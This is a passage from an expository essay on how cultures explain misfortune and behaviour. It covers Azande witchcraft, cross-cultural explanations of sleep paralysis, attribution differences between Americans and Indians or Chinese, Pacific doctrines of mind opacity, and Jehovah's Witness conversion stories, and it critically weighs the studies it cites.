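| Integrated: one works through the other | A witch put an infected person in the victim's path | 38% |

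(The percentages add up to more than 100 because one person could give several types of explanation.) The integrated explanations closely resemble the second spear. They keep the biological cause and add witchcraft to explain why the virus reached this person. But someone who gives a target-dependent explanation, saying that a patient only seems to have AIDS, rejects the correct cause in that case. Supernatural explanations can therefore displace physical ones, even though they do not in the granary example.

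People outside Africa also combine natural and supernatural explanations. Legare and colleagues cite a study in which people in both India and the United States accepted biological and supernatural explanations for the same illnesses, although they favoured the biological ones. In a 2007 Gallup poll, 24% of Americans agreed both that humans had evolved from earlier forms of life and that humans were created in their present form within the past 10,000 years. These two explanations contradict each other, unlike the Azande explanations of the granary's collapse by termites and witchcraft.

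People do not always think of the natural explanation first, either. *Ecological and cosmological coexistence thinking in a hypervariable environment* reports interviews about economic success and failure with farmers, foragers and fishermen in Madagascar. They listed three causes on average, and roughly four-fifths of these were supernatural. The proportion was similar whether they had heard an economic or a religious version of a story, though with fewer than 40 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

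### Explanations in 114 societies

Joshua Conrad Jackson and his colleagues published a much broader comparison in 2023. As they explain in Behavioral Scientist's *God of the Gaps*, they examined ethnographic records of 114 nonindustrial societies from the eighteenth to the twentieth centuries. They looked for supernatural explanations of three natural phenomena and three social ones, meaning events caused by people. According to Discover's *Why We Believe That the Supernatural Causes Natural Events*, they rated these explanations in each society as absent, uncommon or common.

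| Phenomenon | Societies with a supernatural explanation |
|---|---|
| Disease | 96% |
| Food scarcity | 92% |
| Natural hazards | 90% |
| Murder | 82% |
| Warfare | 67% |
| Theft | 26% |

The average is 93% for the natural phenomena and 58% for the social ones. The low figure for theft accounts for much of the gap, and the figure for murder is not far below that for natural hazards.

Jackson and colleagues think people explain an event by looking for someone who meant it to happen, and turn to spirits or witches when they can't see a human culprit. They mention research in which people were more likely to attribute a family's death to God if a dam had burst by itself than if a worker had released the water. The Azande fit this idea fairly well, since they did not look for a witch when one tribesman had murdered another. But they did look for one when a foreigner had killed a Zande. In that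 case they knew that a man had thrown the spear, but he was out of their reach.

Supernatural explanations of social events were more common in larger and more urban societies. The researchers suggest this is because people there trust each other less or find it harder to identify a thief or murderer, but say their study can't establish the reason.

The percentages are of societies, not people or events. A society where everyone blamed fever on witches would count towards the 96%, and so would one where a few people blamed it on an angry ancestor. In both, many people might also have known a physical cause. So we can't tell from these figures how often supernatural explanations replaced natural ones.

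The figures also depend on what ethnographers wrote down. A visitor might record a story that spirits cause earthquakes and leave out a dull remark about a careless neighbour. This would inflate all six figures, but it would create the difference between natural and social events only if ethnographers asked about gods and spirits more often when the subject was disease than when it was theft, which is quite possible. The Psychologist identifies the Burusho of northern Pakistan as the only society with no recorded supernatural explanation for any of the six kinds of event, but their ethnographer may not have mentioned one. Neighbouring societies may also have borrowed explanations from each other, in which case there were fewer than 114 independent cases.

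### What people say, believe and do

An ethnographer mostly hears what people are willing to say, and Evans-Pritchard noticed that this depended on who was listening. When a very old man died, people outside his family said he had died of old age, but not in front of his relatives, who insisted that witchcraft had killed him. Nobody admitted to breaking a taboo before consulting the poison oracle, but when the oracle gave a false answer, everyone agreed that somebody might have broken one.

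People with AIDS have a particular reason to blame witchcraft in public. Legare points out in *How People Use Science and the Supernatural to Explain Traumatic Events*, for the Center for Humans and Nature, that this explanation shifts the shame of a sexually transmitted disease from the patient to the witch and offers hope of a cure if someone can lift the curse. A patient who privately blames unprotected sex but tells his family that he was bewitched is lying rather than confabulating. The participants in Legare and Gelman's studies had less reason to pretend because they were explaining the illnesses of imaginary strangers, but this also means that their answers do not show how people explain their own illness.

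People can use their culture's word for an experience without believing the explanation behind it. In *Beliefs about sleep paralysis in Turkey*, 88% of students knew sleep paralysis by the name of a supernatural creature, but only 17% said the creature might have caused theirs.

What people do about a misfortune is often better evidence of belief than what they say, because acting takes effort or money. The political scientist Ashforth describes how much money, time and energy South Africans spend on protection against invisible forces. But people can also believe in a cause and do nothing. A Zande who had suffered an irreversible loss would blame witchcraft in general and rarely try to identify the witch. He was much more likely to consult an oracle about an illness that had just begun, because he might still persuade the witch to stop.

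Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, argue that the belief that misfortunes are caused by other people's occult malice is false and so harmful that it is hard to see why it persists. The Azande limited some of the harm by acting on the belief mainly when they thought it would help. The remaining harm fell unevenly. People looked for witches among their enemies, and the article *Witchcraft* notes that the acknowledged witches therefore tended to be unpopular people, while nobles were immune from accusation. Who was blamed depended on who disliked whom, and could have been predicted without knowing what had made the victim ill.

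The Azande believed that a witch could harm someone without being aware of it. The accused might deny the charge or, according to Evans-Pritchard, reply that he knew of no harm he had done and was sorry if he had done any unwittingly.

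## Sleep paralysis: one bodily cause, different local explanations

People in Cairo, Copenhagen and the Italian region of Abruzzo sometimes wake up unable to move or speak, often feeling that somebody hostile is in the room. This condition, sleep paralysis, has the same main cause everywhere, but local explanations differ. Sleep paralysis therefore comes close to the test of one cause in two cultures, which the Zande cases could not provide.

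The most vivid dreams tend to come in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. During this stage, the brainstem blocks the nerve cells that drive the muscles, which stops sleepers from acting out their dreams and hurting themselves. In sleep paralysis, a person starts to wake up before this block lifts. She may also still be dreaming, so she can see or hear things that are not there while aware of her real bedroom. *Meditation-Relaxation (MR Therapy) for Sleep Paralysis* (Jalal, Moruzzi and colleagues, 2020) cites laboratory recordings that show signs of waking and of REM sleep at the same time.

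*Characteristics of Sleep Paralysis and Its Association with Anxiety Symptoms, Perceived Stress* describes a few patterns in the hallucinations. Some people sense an intruder and may see a dark shape. Others feel tightness in the chest, struggle to breathe, and may see a figure sitting on them. People can also feel that they are floating or leaving their body. The chest pressure may come partly from lying on the back, which can narrow the airways and squeeze the lungs. Jalal, Romanelli and Hinton (2020), in *Sleep paralysis in Italy*, found that 55% of sufferers had their episodes in that position.

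Researchers know less about why a particular person has an episode on a particular night. Lack of sleep can trigger one. People often suspect stress too, but Live Science's *Sleep Paralysis Is Linked to Stress (and Supernatural Beliefs)* reports that the cause was still unclear after the psychologist Alice Gregory and her colleagues reviewed 42 studies. A sufferer who blames a stressful week may be right, or the episodes may have contributed to the stress.

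### Jinn, brains and the Pandafeche

*Explanations of sleep paralysis among Egyptian college students and the general population* (2014), by Baland Jalal, Devon Hinton and their colleagues, compared sufferers from three groups: 89 members of the public in Cairo, 44 people from the American University in Cairo and 59 people in Copenhagen. Of the Cairo public, 48% blamed jinn, spirit-like creatures that in Islamic tradition can possess, harm and kill people, and 71% gave a supernatural explanation of some kind, including jinn. Danes mostly regarded sleep paralysis as an odd bodily event, and in related research 95% of Danish sufferers accepted a physical cause, such as a malfunction in the brain.

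Jalal and colleagues asked 68 sufferers in Abruzzo whether they knew a name for the experience, and 84% mentioned the Pandafeche, which local people describe as a witch, a ghost or a cat-like creature. Only 38% thought it might have caused their own episodes.

In *Beliefs about sleep paralysis in Turkey*, ten of the 59 Turkish students suspected a supernatural creature, but only four of them were certain. The other six also considered natural causes such as stress or tiredness. Yet 22 of the 59 used religious or traditional protection against further attacks, such as prayer or a talisman containing verses from the Quran. Some of them may have believed more than they told a university interviewer. But a prayer takes little effort, and a student might say one without having decided what causes sleep paralysis.

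The Danes gave the correct kind of cause, but they can't have felt their brainstems blocking their nerve cells. A Dane who blames her brain must have learned that explanation from someone else, just as an Egyptian learned about jinn, so even the correct explanation is a cultural template. Danes who had never had an episode might well have given the same explanation, but the researchers questioned only sufferers, so there is no comparison group.

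Nationality is also only a rough guide to which template a person will use. People at the American University in Cairo blamed the supernatural less often than the Cairo public and more often than the Danes, though the difference from the Danes was only marginally significant. Education may account for the gap within Cairo, but people at the university probably also differed from other Cairenes in wealth and contact with foreigners. Of the 47 Muslim psychiatric outpatients studied in *The Attribution of Mental Health Problems to Jinn*, 11 described a being that sat on their chest, but only two of those 11 were convinced that jinn were to blame.

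### The Old Hag

In Newfoundland, people blamed sleep paralysis on the Old Hag. NUVO's *Canadian Urban Legends* describes her as a withered woman with long hair who sits on sleepers and pins them down. Some people reportedly slept on their backs with a board of upright nails on their chest, so that she would stab herself.

The folklorist David Hufford, who worked at a folklore archive in Newfoundland in the early 1970s, objected to scholars' usual explanation of such stories, which he called the cultural source hypothesis. *Night Terrors* (2010), a review of his book, describes two versions of it. In one, there is only a tradition, and nobody claims to have had the experience. In the other, something does happen to people, but they misinterpret it.

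Hufford argued the reverse in *The Terror That Comes in the Night* (1982). He found that people described much the same experience whether or not they knew the tradition. If someone who has never heard of the Old Hag can wake up paralysed, with a weight on her chest and a presence in the room, the story did not create the experience. More likely, the experience gave rise to the story. Hufford estimated that about 15% of people have such an episode at some point. His essay *Beings Without Bodies* extends the argument to other spiritual experiences, including very pleasant ones.

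If Hufford is right, a cultural template can combine good observations with a false cause. The Newfoundlanders were wrong about the hag but described the paralysis and pressure accurately. Psychologists who classed the experience as a bad dream or night terror had a more respectable explanation but overlooked what made the experience distinctive.

Both views predict that a Newfoundlander who knows the story may see a hag, so testing them requires people who don't know it. These people should rarely wake up to a crushing weight or a hostile presence if tradition creates the experience, but about as often as anyone else if the experience comes first. It is hard to be sure, though, that somebody has never heard of such a thing. A woman may have forgotten a story from childhood, or she may have read about the hag after her episode and now remember the episode differently, as some women remembered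 their periods as worse than they were. It would be better to ask a large group of teenagers what they know, wait for their first episodes, and have them write down what happened as soon as they can move.

The earlier comparisons favour Hufford on the general outline of the experience. Danes hallucinated about as often as Egyptians (31% against 34%), although they had no elaborate tradition about it. *Sleep Paralysis in Brazilian Folklore and Other Cultures* reports that a Mexican name for sleep paralysis means "a dead body climbed on top of me", and that Catalans tell of the Pesanta, a black dog or cat that treads on sleepers' chests. Laboured breathing could suggest a weight to people anywhere. But it can't explain why the Pesanta has holes in its paws, like the pierced hand of the Fradinho da Mão Furada, the figure behind a similar Brazilian tale. Storytellers probably borrowed that detail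 from one another.

Tradition seems to have more influence on who the intruder is. In Abruzzo, two people saw women in old-fashioned clothes, two saw local women whose neighbours had once thought they were witches, and one saw the shadow of a cat as big as a man. These descriptions fit the Pandafeche, but a researcher who knows the folklore could easily interpret any woman in a long skirt as a witch. Eight people saw only a vague human shadow. A few Italians who gave a purely physical explanation still said they had seen the Pandafeche. They had evidently taken the figure's name, and perhaps its shape, from the tradition without believing that it was real.

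### When the explanation makes things worse

Jalal and Hinton think a frightening explanation can also affect the body. Suppose Amal believes that a jinn is trying to kill her. She panics and tries to move. Muscles normally send the brain signals about how tightly they are clenched, but paralysed muscles don't. According to the theory, her efforts may therefore produce tightness, pain or spasms, which she takes for the jinn's grip. Her fear grows, and the hallucination may become more vivid and the paralysis last longer. Afterwards she dreads going to bed, sleeps badly and wakes more often during REM sleep, which gives the paralysis more chances to occur.

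If this is right, Amal's explanation is false, but her belief in it helps cause her later episodes. If someone asked her why last night was so bad, she would probably blame the jinn without mentioning that belief.

Jalal and colleagues set their results from 67 sufferers in Abruzzo beside earlier ones from Egypt and Denmark:

| | Egypt | Denmark | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of episodes in a lifetime | 19.4 | 6.0 | 21.2 |
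| Mean length of an episode, as sufferers estimated it | 5.2 min | 4.2 min | 5.0 min |
| Feared dying from it | 50% | 17% | 42% |
| Hallucinated | 34% | 31% | 78% |

Fear follows the predicted pattern quite closely, but hallucinations do not. The Egyptians believed in a dangerous attacker, yet they hallucinated hardly more often than the Danes. The Italian figure is much higher, but the researchers used an expanded questionnaire there, which may have prompted people to report more hallucinations.

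The difference in length is fragile. People are poor at judging time while paralysed, and one Italian estimated that an episode had lasted 75 minutes. If all 67 people gave an estimate, the mean for the other 66 would be

*(67 × 5.0 − 75) / 66 = 3.9 minutes*

which is less than the Danish figure. A few frequent sufferers also raise the average number of episodes. About half the Italians had had no more than four in their lives, although one reported 250.

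How participants were recruited also makes the comparison harder. The researchers found Italians through acquaintances and websites, then asked them to recommend others. Someone who has had dozens of frightening attacks is more likely to have talked about them, and so to be recommended. Friends may also share a story. Four participants said they had found bites or bruises after a Pandafeche attack, and all four knew one another.

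The 143 Egyptian and 58 Danish sufferers were similar in age and sex, but they could still have differed in stress, trauma or sleeping habits. The number of episodes they reported also depends on memory. An Egyptian who thinks a jinn attacked him may be more likely to remember the episode than a Dane who dismisses it as a strange dream. If so, the explanation would affect how many episodes people remember without causing any.

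A comparison within Egypt avoids some of these problems. Egyptian sufferers who blamed supernatural forces were more afraid and reported longer paralysis than those who did not. There was no such link in Denmark, but so few Danes blamed the supernatural that one would have been hard to detect. The Egyptian result is the best evidence for the loop, but cause and effect could run the other way. A long, terrifying episode may convince a doubter that jinn exist, while a mild one is easy to attribute to tiredness. Anxious people may also be more prone both to sleep paralysis and to alarming explanations of it.

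Cheyne (2016), in *Animal "Hypnosis" and Waking Nightmares*, describes intense fear as an almost universal part of sleep paralysis. He compares sleep paralysis with the immobility that some animals show when restrained, which becomes stronger under threat. A local explanation, such as a belief in jinn, may add to the fear, but it is unlikely to be the only source.

More recent work has not settled the direction of cause. *The incubus phenomenon* (2022) reports that 5% of psychiatric inpatients of Western European descent had felt a being on their chest, against 16% of other inpatients. Among the 606 students in the same study, the rates work out at about 11% for those of Western European descent and 13% for the others, so descent made little difference. Green (2025) reviewed 18 studies of sleep paralysis and mental health and found strong associations with trauma, anxiety and stress. But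 in many of these studies, researchers questioned people only once, so it is difficult to tell which came first.

### Changing the explanation

Researchers can't control whether children grow up believing in jinn, but they can offer some sufferers a new explanation and see whether their episodes improve. *How to Make the Ghosts in my Bedroom Disappear?* (Jalal, 2016) proposed a treatment that begins with a new explanation. During an attack, the sufferer first reconsiders what it means, then distances herself from it emotionally, turns her attention inwards in meditation, and relaxes her muscles.

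Jalal, Moruzzi and colleagues tried the treatment on six patients with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder that often involves sleep paralysis, while four others practised deep breathing. The six averaged 14 episodes in the month before treatment and 6.5 in its final month. The average for the other four went from 4.5 to 5.25.

The treatment may not have caused this improvement. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and those who received the treatment started with three times as many episodes as those who did not. People often improve after an unusually bad month, even without treatment. The results also don't fit the proposed loop very well. If a less frightening explanation had broken the loop, fear should have fallen, but the average fear rating went only from 4.2 to 3.6 on a ten-point scale. Neither this change nor the fall in estimated duration was statistically reliable. And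 since the treatment combined reappraisal with meditation and relaxation, the improvement may have had nothing to do with what patients believed.

These patients were also attending a narcolepsy clinic, where they had presumably already heard a medical explanation. Hinton's work with traumatised Cambodians is more relevant. Many Cambodians attribute sleep paralysis to a ghost that pushes the sleeper down, and some fear that their heart will stop. Jalal (2017), in *Response*, explains that Hinton's therapy teaches patients about the condition and tries to change their most catastrophic beliefs. He and Hinton have since used it with traumatised Egyptians and South Africans. A patient could stop believing that an attack will kill her but still believe in the ghost, so the therapy's success would not show that the supernatural explanation itself caused the harm.

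Doctors already consider the patient's explanation of sleep paralysis part of the problem. *Behavioural and Cognitive-Behavioural Treatments of Parasomnias* recommends that they first offer reassurance and take the patient's cultural explanation into account, but it reports no known controlled study of behavioural treatment. In a commentary on Jalal's proposal, Sharpless and Doghramji (2017) concluded that no treatment for chronic, severe cases yet had compelling evidence.

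Some sufferers keep a supernatural explanation after learning the physiology, so new explanations may not displace old ones. Knowing the physiology may not be enough to remove the distress, either. *A case of sleep paralysis in medical student* (Nikolaev, Orlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthy 24-year-old who, as a medical student, could presumably have looked up the cause himself. His attitude to his episodes was changing with the help of rational psychotherapy and writing poetry.

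## The same behaviour explained in different countries

It may not be surprising that people explain an experience as strange as sleep paralysis in different ways. Psychologists have also compared how people in different countries explain ordinary behaviour, such as helping a neighbour or cheating a friend. They usually sort the explanations into those that name a disposition (a lasting feature of the person, such as a trait, an attitude or an ability) and those that name the circumstances, such as a duty, a shortage of money or pressure from other people.

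Early experiments, mostly with Americans and Europeans, suggested that people give too much weight to dispositions when they explain what others do. Psychologists called this the fundamental attribution error and tended to assume that everyone made it. Joan Miller tested that assumption in *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984).

### Chicago and Mysore

Miller asked adults and children aged 8, 11 and 15 in Chicago and in Mysore, a city in southern India, to describe good and bad things that people they knew had done, and to explain why those people had done them. Her main sample in Mysore was Hindu.

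Miller then sorted the reasons they gave. An American's remark about a woman, "That's just the type of person she is", counted as a disposition, while an Indian's remark that a man was unemployed counted as a circumstance. (Macmillan's *12.3 Culture*, a textbook chapter, quotes both.) The adults differed considerably:

| Share of adults' reasons | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Bad acts: dispositions | 45% | 15% |
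| Bad acts: circumstances | 14% | 32% |
| Good acts: dispositions | 35% | 22% |
| Good acts: circumstances | 22% | 49% |

The columns do not add up to 100% for either kind of act, because people also gave reasons that fitted neither heading. Textbooks often leave these out. In a chart of Miller's results, Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions* divides the dispositions by the total of dispositions and circumstances. For bad acts, that gives

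*United States: 45 / (45 + 14) = 76%*

*India: 15 / (15 + 32) = 32%*

The gap is 30 percentage points on the first measure and 44 on the second. The difference is real on either measure, but the second makes it look as if people could choose from only two kinds of explanation.

Lillard (1997), in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, points out that researchers have mostly compared traits with situations, so nobody knows how often people in different cultures use other kinds of explanation. Suppose a woman is jiggling her leg. She may be a nervous person (a trait) or be about to give a speech (a situation). But she may also believe that jiggling burns off weight, be nervous because of her mother-in-law, or have just drunk three cups of coffee. Some people would attribute the jiggling to a spirit or the planets.

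### Why age matters

The youngest participants in Chicago and Mysore, aged 8 and 11, explained behaviour in much the same way, with few significant differences, according to the study notes *Cultural Differences*. With age, Americans mentioned dispositions more often, while Indians increasingly mentioned circumstances.

This pattern is hard to explain by an inborn difference, unless that difference appears only late in childhood. It also counts against the idea that Indians develop the same way of thinking more slowly. If they did, Indian adults should have sounded like American children, but their explanations had changed with age in a different direction from Americans'. The obvious explanation is that children gradually learn which reasons the adults around them give. Lillard suggests that children will consider a huge variety of explanations and keep the ones their culture repeats.

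She supports this with an older observation by the anthropologist Margaret Mead. American children tended to treat objects as if they were alive, although their parents did not. Among the Manus of what is now Papua New Guinea, the parents tended to do this and the children did not. Mead thought Manus children were more matter-of-fact because their parents stressed physical causes and did not give them explanations in which objects were alive. If Mead was right, children's explanations depend on how adults talk to them, which may differ from what the adults believe.

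But children also learn facts as they grow up. An adult in Mysore may have had more obligations to relatives and employers than an adult in Chicago, and so less freedom. If so, Indians who mentioned circumstances more often as they got older may have been getting better at explaining the behaviour around them. Miller's participants also chose their own examples, so the Indians may have described acts that depended more on circumstances.

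Miller therefore asked some Americans to explain acts that Indians had described. In one, a lawyer was riding a motorcycle when his passenger was thrown off and hit his head. The lawyer left him at a hospital and went on to court without waiting to hear how serious the injury was. Indians tended to mention the lawyer's duty to his client, whereas Americans were more likely to call him irresponsible. Across such stories, the Americans still cited dispositions more than the Indians did, so the choice of examples can't account for the whole difference.

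This comparison held the acts constant, but not what people knew about them. An American who has never been to Mysore may not know what a lawyer there owes his client, and so wouldn't mention that duty in his explanation. The reverse comparison, with Indians explaining acts that Americans had described, would help. If Indians also mentioned circumstances less often when the setting was foreign, some of the difference would come from local knowledge.

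Differences can appear at a younger age than Miller found. In *Culture, causal attributions, and development*, American and Chinese children aged 4 and 6 watched people act and then explained why they acted that way. The American 6-year-olds mentioned the person more often than the American 4-year-olds did, but the Chinese children showed no such age difference.

The researchers had also arranged the evidence to point to either the person or the situation. For example, if Anna plays on every toy and Beth plays on none, the cause is probably something about the girls. If both play on the trampoline and both avoid the bicycle, the cause is more likely to be the toys. Children from both countries took notice when the evidence pointed to the person, but only the Americans did when it pointed to the situation. This is the opposite of what we would expect if growing up in China simply made children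 more alert to circumstances.

### Two killings and some fish

In November 1991, Gang Lu, a Chinese physics student at the University of Iowa, shot and killed five people and then himself. He had lost a prize competition and appealed without success. Two weeks later Thomas McIlvane, an American postal worker who had lost his job and his appeal, killed four people and himself at a post office in Michigan.

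The psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared how English-language and Chinese-language newspapers explained these crimes. In *Culture and Cause* (1994), they found that the English-language papers put more emphasis on the killers' dispositions, while the Chinese-language papers put more on their situations. For example, *New York Times* reporters wrote about Lu's bad temper and disturbed mind. Reporters at the *World Journal*, a Chinese-language paper published in the United States, mentioned his poor relations with his adviser and his isolation from other Chinese people.

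Lu was Chinese and McIlvane was American. American journalists also stressed McIlvane's mental instability, and Chinese journalists also stressed that he had just been dismissed. This suggests that the difference did not come from journalists making excuses for their own countrymen and blaming foreigners, which Lu's crime alone could not have ruled out.

The reporters may still have had different information. A Chinese-speaking journalist could talk more easily to Lu's Chinese friends, who would know about his quarrels. Morris and Peng therefore also surveyed people about the murders. Chinese respondents again weighed dispositions and circumstances differently from Americans, and were more likely to think the murders might not have happened if the killer's situation had been different, for instance if Lu had found a job.

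The third part of the research used cartoons, so that everyone had the same information. In the social cartoons, a fish moved in relation to a group of other fish. For example, it swam ahead of the group, or the group joined it. In the physical cartoons, an object moved. American and Chinese students judged how much the movement was due to something inside the fish or object and how much to something outside it.

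The two groups differed about the fish but not about the objects. If Chinese students preferred the "outside" end of any rating scale, or saw every event as a product of its surroundings, the groups should have differed about both. Morris and Peng concluded that the groups held different theories of social behaviour in particular.

The cartoon fish are also the clearest case in this section, because they have no personality or relationships that could explain their behaviour. They move as they do because somebody drew them that way, so any motive has to come from the viewer.

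The contrast with physical events may be weaker than it first appeared. In 2003, Peng and Eric Knowles reported that, among people with no training in physics, Americans explained physical events more by properties of the object, such as its weight, and Chinese people more by its surroundings, such as the water or air it moved through. The earlier cartoons may not have revealed this difference because their objects were too simple, or because both groups had learned the same physics at school.

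### What carries the explanations

*Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* (Morris, Menon and Ames, 2001) suggests that people learn from stories, religious texts, laws and institutions what kinds of thing can act on purpose. One person may blame a war on a leader's cunning, another on the will of a nation, and a third on the anger of God. American texts tend to credit individuals, as when Emerson called an institution "the lengthened shadow of one man". Confucian writings give more importance to families and governments.

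On this view, Chinese people may look for lasting intentions and character as readily as Americans do, but in groups such as families or companies rather than in individuals. A boss who blames a scandal on a bank's greed is explaining it this way. It would therefore be misleading to say that Chinese people explain behaviour by circumstances.

Morris, Menon and Ames also think that people know more than one such theory and use whichever comes to mind most easily. An experiment with bicultural students supports this. According to Lumen Learning, Ying-yi Hong, Morris and their colleagues randomly assigned students in Hong Kong, who had grown up with both Chinese traditions and British administration, to see images associated with America, images associated with China, or neutral images. Those who saw the Chinese images then gave more weight to outside causes when they explained a fish's movement.

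Comparisons between Americans and Indians are harder to interpret because the two groups also differ in income, schooling and much else. These students were randomly assigned to the pictures, so any other differences between the groups were due to chance. A later experiment produced a similar but modest result. On a five-point scale, people's average agreement with outside causes was 3.27 after a reminder of Chinese culture, 2.94 after a reminder of American culture and 3.03 without a reminder. The average without a reminder did not differ reliably from either of the other two.

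### How well the findings have held up

Macmillan's chapter says later research confirmed Miller's finding, with people in the Middle East, South Asia and East Asia citing dispositions less than Americans did when explaining things like crime and sport. This is broadly true, but there are exceptions.

In 2006, researchers in Taiwan objected that Morris and Peng had relied on an unusual sample and on two murder stories that did not match in content. They balanced the nationality of the people in the stories, questioned students who lived in Taiwan, and could not reproduce the result. They then asked people why a candidate had lost Taiwan's 2000 presidential election. Although all of them lived in the same society, those who had not supported the candidate blamed the candidate's dispositions more than supporters did.

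The Taiwanese researchers also found a gap in the reasoning, because noticing someone's circumstances does not always make his character seem less important. If Mr Lin gives money to a stranger, we think him less generous when we learn that his boss told him to, but more generous when we learn that he is nearly bankrupt. People who pay close attention to circumstances could therefore give more dispositional explanations, depending on what the circumstances are.

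People in East Asia do show the tendency that Miller questioned. In 1999, Douglas Krull and colleagues reported that people in collectivist cultures, which emphasise ties to the group, also took an essay to reflect its writer's real opinion even though someone else had chosen its position.

No large replication of Miller's interviews or of the newspaper comparison is known. Bender and Beller, reviewing research on how people think about causes, say that the role of culture has received astonishingly little attention and remains poorly understood. Countries are also crude units for such comparisons. Lillard's *Developing a Cultural Theory of Mind* describes differences in how people explain behaviour within the United States.

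People's explanations probably differ on average between some countries, and reminders of a culture can probably shift them. It is much less certain how large the difference is and which events it applies to.

### Who was right about the murders?

According to Macmillan, people who think about circumstances avoid the fundamental attribution error. To know that, researchers would need to measure the effect of the circumstances, as Nisbett and Bellows did with the spilled coffee. They can't do this in Lu's case, because nobody can observe what he would have done in 1991 if he had won the prize.

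If we could somehow establish dispositions' true share of the responsibility for the bad acts in Miller's study, and if people's mentions reflected the share they had in mind, we could compare both groups with the true share. The Americans' 76% would be closer if it were above the midpoint of 54%, and the Indians' 32% would be closer if it were below. At exactly 54%, the groups would be equally wrong in opposite directions. The difference between the groups is the same in every case, so we can't use it to determine which of them made the error.

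It may not make sense to divide the responsibility in this way. Most students who lose a prize don't kill anyone, so an American could say that Lu's character must have made the difference. But Lu presumably had much the same character for years without killing anyone, so a Chinese reader could reply that it must have been his recent disappointments. The American is comparing Lu with other students, and the Chinese reader is comparing him with himself a year earlier. Both can be right, because they are answering slightly different questions, and the murders may well have resulted from his character and his failures together.

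Culture might then influence the question people hear in "why did he do it?" as well as the answer they give. Somewhat similarly, the Azande and Evans-Pritchard agreed that termites had made the granary collapse but disagreed about what was left to explain. Temper and disappointment are both real causes, though, so neither newspaper's readers had to accept anything false.

### A warning from the textbooks

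Another well-known claim is a reason for caution about such patterns. In 1971, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by dispositions. For example, I might blame uneven pavement when I trip but clumsiness when you do. Textbooks presented this as an established fact for decades.

Bertram Malle checked it in 2006 by combining the results of 173 published studies. He expressed the size of the difference as

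*d = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation)*

where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small effect. Malle's averages ranged from −0.016 to 0.095, depending on how he measured the difference, and after he corrected for the likelihood that journals had rejected disappointing results, the average was zero. A few studies that supported the claim had been cited again and again, while many that did not had been ignored.

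People were more likely to blame circumstances for their own failures than for someone else's. For good events the pattern was reversed, so the two effects largely cancelled out. A psychologist who studied only failures would have found good evidence for the mistaken conclusion that people generally attribute their own outcomes to circumstances more than they do other people's.

Malle's result does not directly concern culture or overturn Miller's finding, but it suggests looking at good and bad acts separately in her data. Americans mentioned dispositions more for bad acts than for good ones, whereas Indians did the reverse, so the gap between the two groups was 30 points for bad acts and 13 for good ones. Morris and Peng studied murders, which are extremely bad acts, and might have found a smaller cultural difference if they had studied kind acts instead.

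### Places where people decline to explain

In parts of the Pacific, people often won't say why somebody else acted, though all these researchers assumed that people would. Robbins and Rumsey (2008), in *Cultural and Linguistic Anthropology and the Opacity of Other Minds*, drew attention to societies where people say that nobody can know what goes on in another person's mind. They called this the doctrine of the opacity of other minds. For example, someone asked why a neighbour has left the village may reply only that she can't see into his heart.

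If this is a belief about minds, she has no explanation to give. If it is a rule about speech, she may have a very good idea why he left but think it rude or dangerous to say so. Robbins and Rumsey were aware of the second possibility. In a passage that Duranti (2015) quotes in *The Anthropology of Intentions*, they discuss what a society's ideas about language allow people to acknowledge aloud.

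Some evidence suggests that the doctrine is more than a rule of politeness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, different ways of imagining the mind have social consequences, including for how people experience illness. In earlier work, Duranti found that people in Samoa tended to hold speakers responsible for the results of their words, whatever they had meant. That would be a sensible way to assign blame if people thought intentions were unknowable.

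Children in Samoa also seem to take longer to grasp that others can be mistaken. Andreas Mayer wrote a dissertation on the subject, *Opacity of other minds, empathy and ‘mindreading’ in Samoa* (2012), and in 2013 he and Birgit Träuble published tests of more than 300 Samoan children. In a typical test, someone puts an object away and leaves the room, and another person moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. Most European and American children get this right by about five, but most Samoan children didn't until about eight.

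That could mean that Samoan children understand less about other minds, or that they were reluctant to tell an adult what someone else was thinking, as a rule about speech would predict. The rule could also delay children's understanding, because those who rarely hear adults discuss motives have fewer chances to learn about them.

Other anthropologists have found more signs of a rule. Rupert Stasch, who worked with the Korowai of Indonesian Papua, argued that they treat knowing minds as a matter of authority. A Korowai who says he does not know another man's thoughts may be acknowledging the other man's right to decide and speak for himself. Bambi Schieffelin described a similar reluctance among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, where guessing aloud at someone's thoughts comes close to gossip, and gossip can cause serious trouble.

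People also probably couldn't get through a day without guessing at each other's intentions. To tell a successful lie, you have to work out what the other person will believe. The philosopher Jerry Fodor said in 1989 that he wouldn't believe an anthropologist who claimed to have found a people who never explained behaviour by beliefs and desires. He was too quick to rule this out, since people can explain an act in other ways. Lillard mentions a man from the Baining of Papua New Guinea who said that a ghost had taken control of him. But her account of the Ilongot of the Philippines supports Fodor's instinct. Ethnographers describe the Ilongot as more interested in social relations than in the inner person, yet the Ilongot explained that men went headhunting to throw off an anger that weighed on their hearts.

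The rule about speech seems the better explanation of why people refuse to state motives, although it may not be the only one, and the answer may differ between islands. Every community restricts which motives people may decently mention, and these societies may just restrict them more. A researcher could test this by letting people show what they think without saying it. For instance, she could tell them that a man has hidden food from his brother and ask them to bet privately on where the brother will look. People who had no idea what others were thinking should do no better than chance.

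## Religious conversion and the learned language of motives

Unlike the Pacific communities that discourage talk about motives, some religious groups expect members to explain how they came to believe, often in public and more than once. The sociologist James Beckford studied such explanations among Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian movement that preaches from door to door under the direction of the Watchtower Society. According to Stark and Iannaccone, he did fieldwork in several British congregations. He published an article on the converts' stories, *Accounting for Conversion*, in 1978.

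According to McKinnon's *The sociology of conversion narratives*, Beckford found that the main character in the Witnesses' stories was the Watchtower Society, not the convert. Converts described a slow, measured recognition that the Society's teaching was true, whereas followers of some other movements spoke of a sudden turning point. Both features match the Witnesses' beliefs about how people come to the truth. A convert who claimed a private flash of inspiration would have implied that she could do without the Society. Someone who knew these beliefs could therefore have predicted the outline of a member's story without meeting her.

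But the outline may also be accurate, because the movement organises the process of conversion as well as supplying the story about it. People usually study with the Witnesses for months before baptism, so a convert who says she gradually came to accept the Society's teaching may simply be describing what happened.

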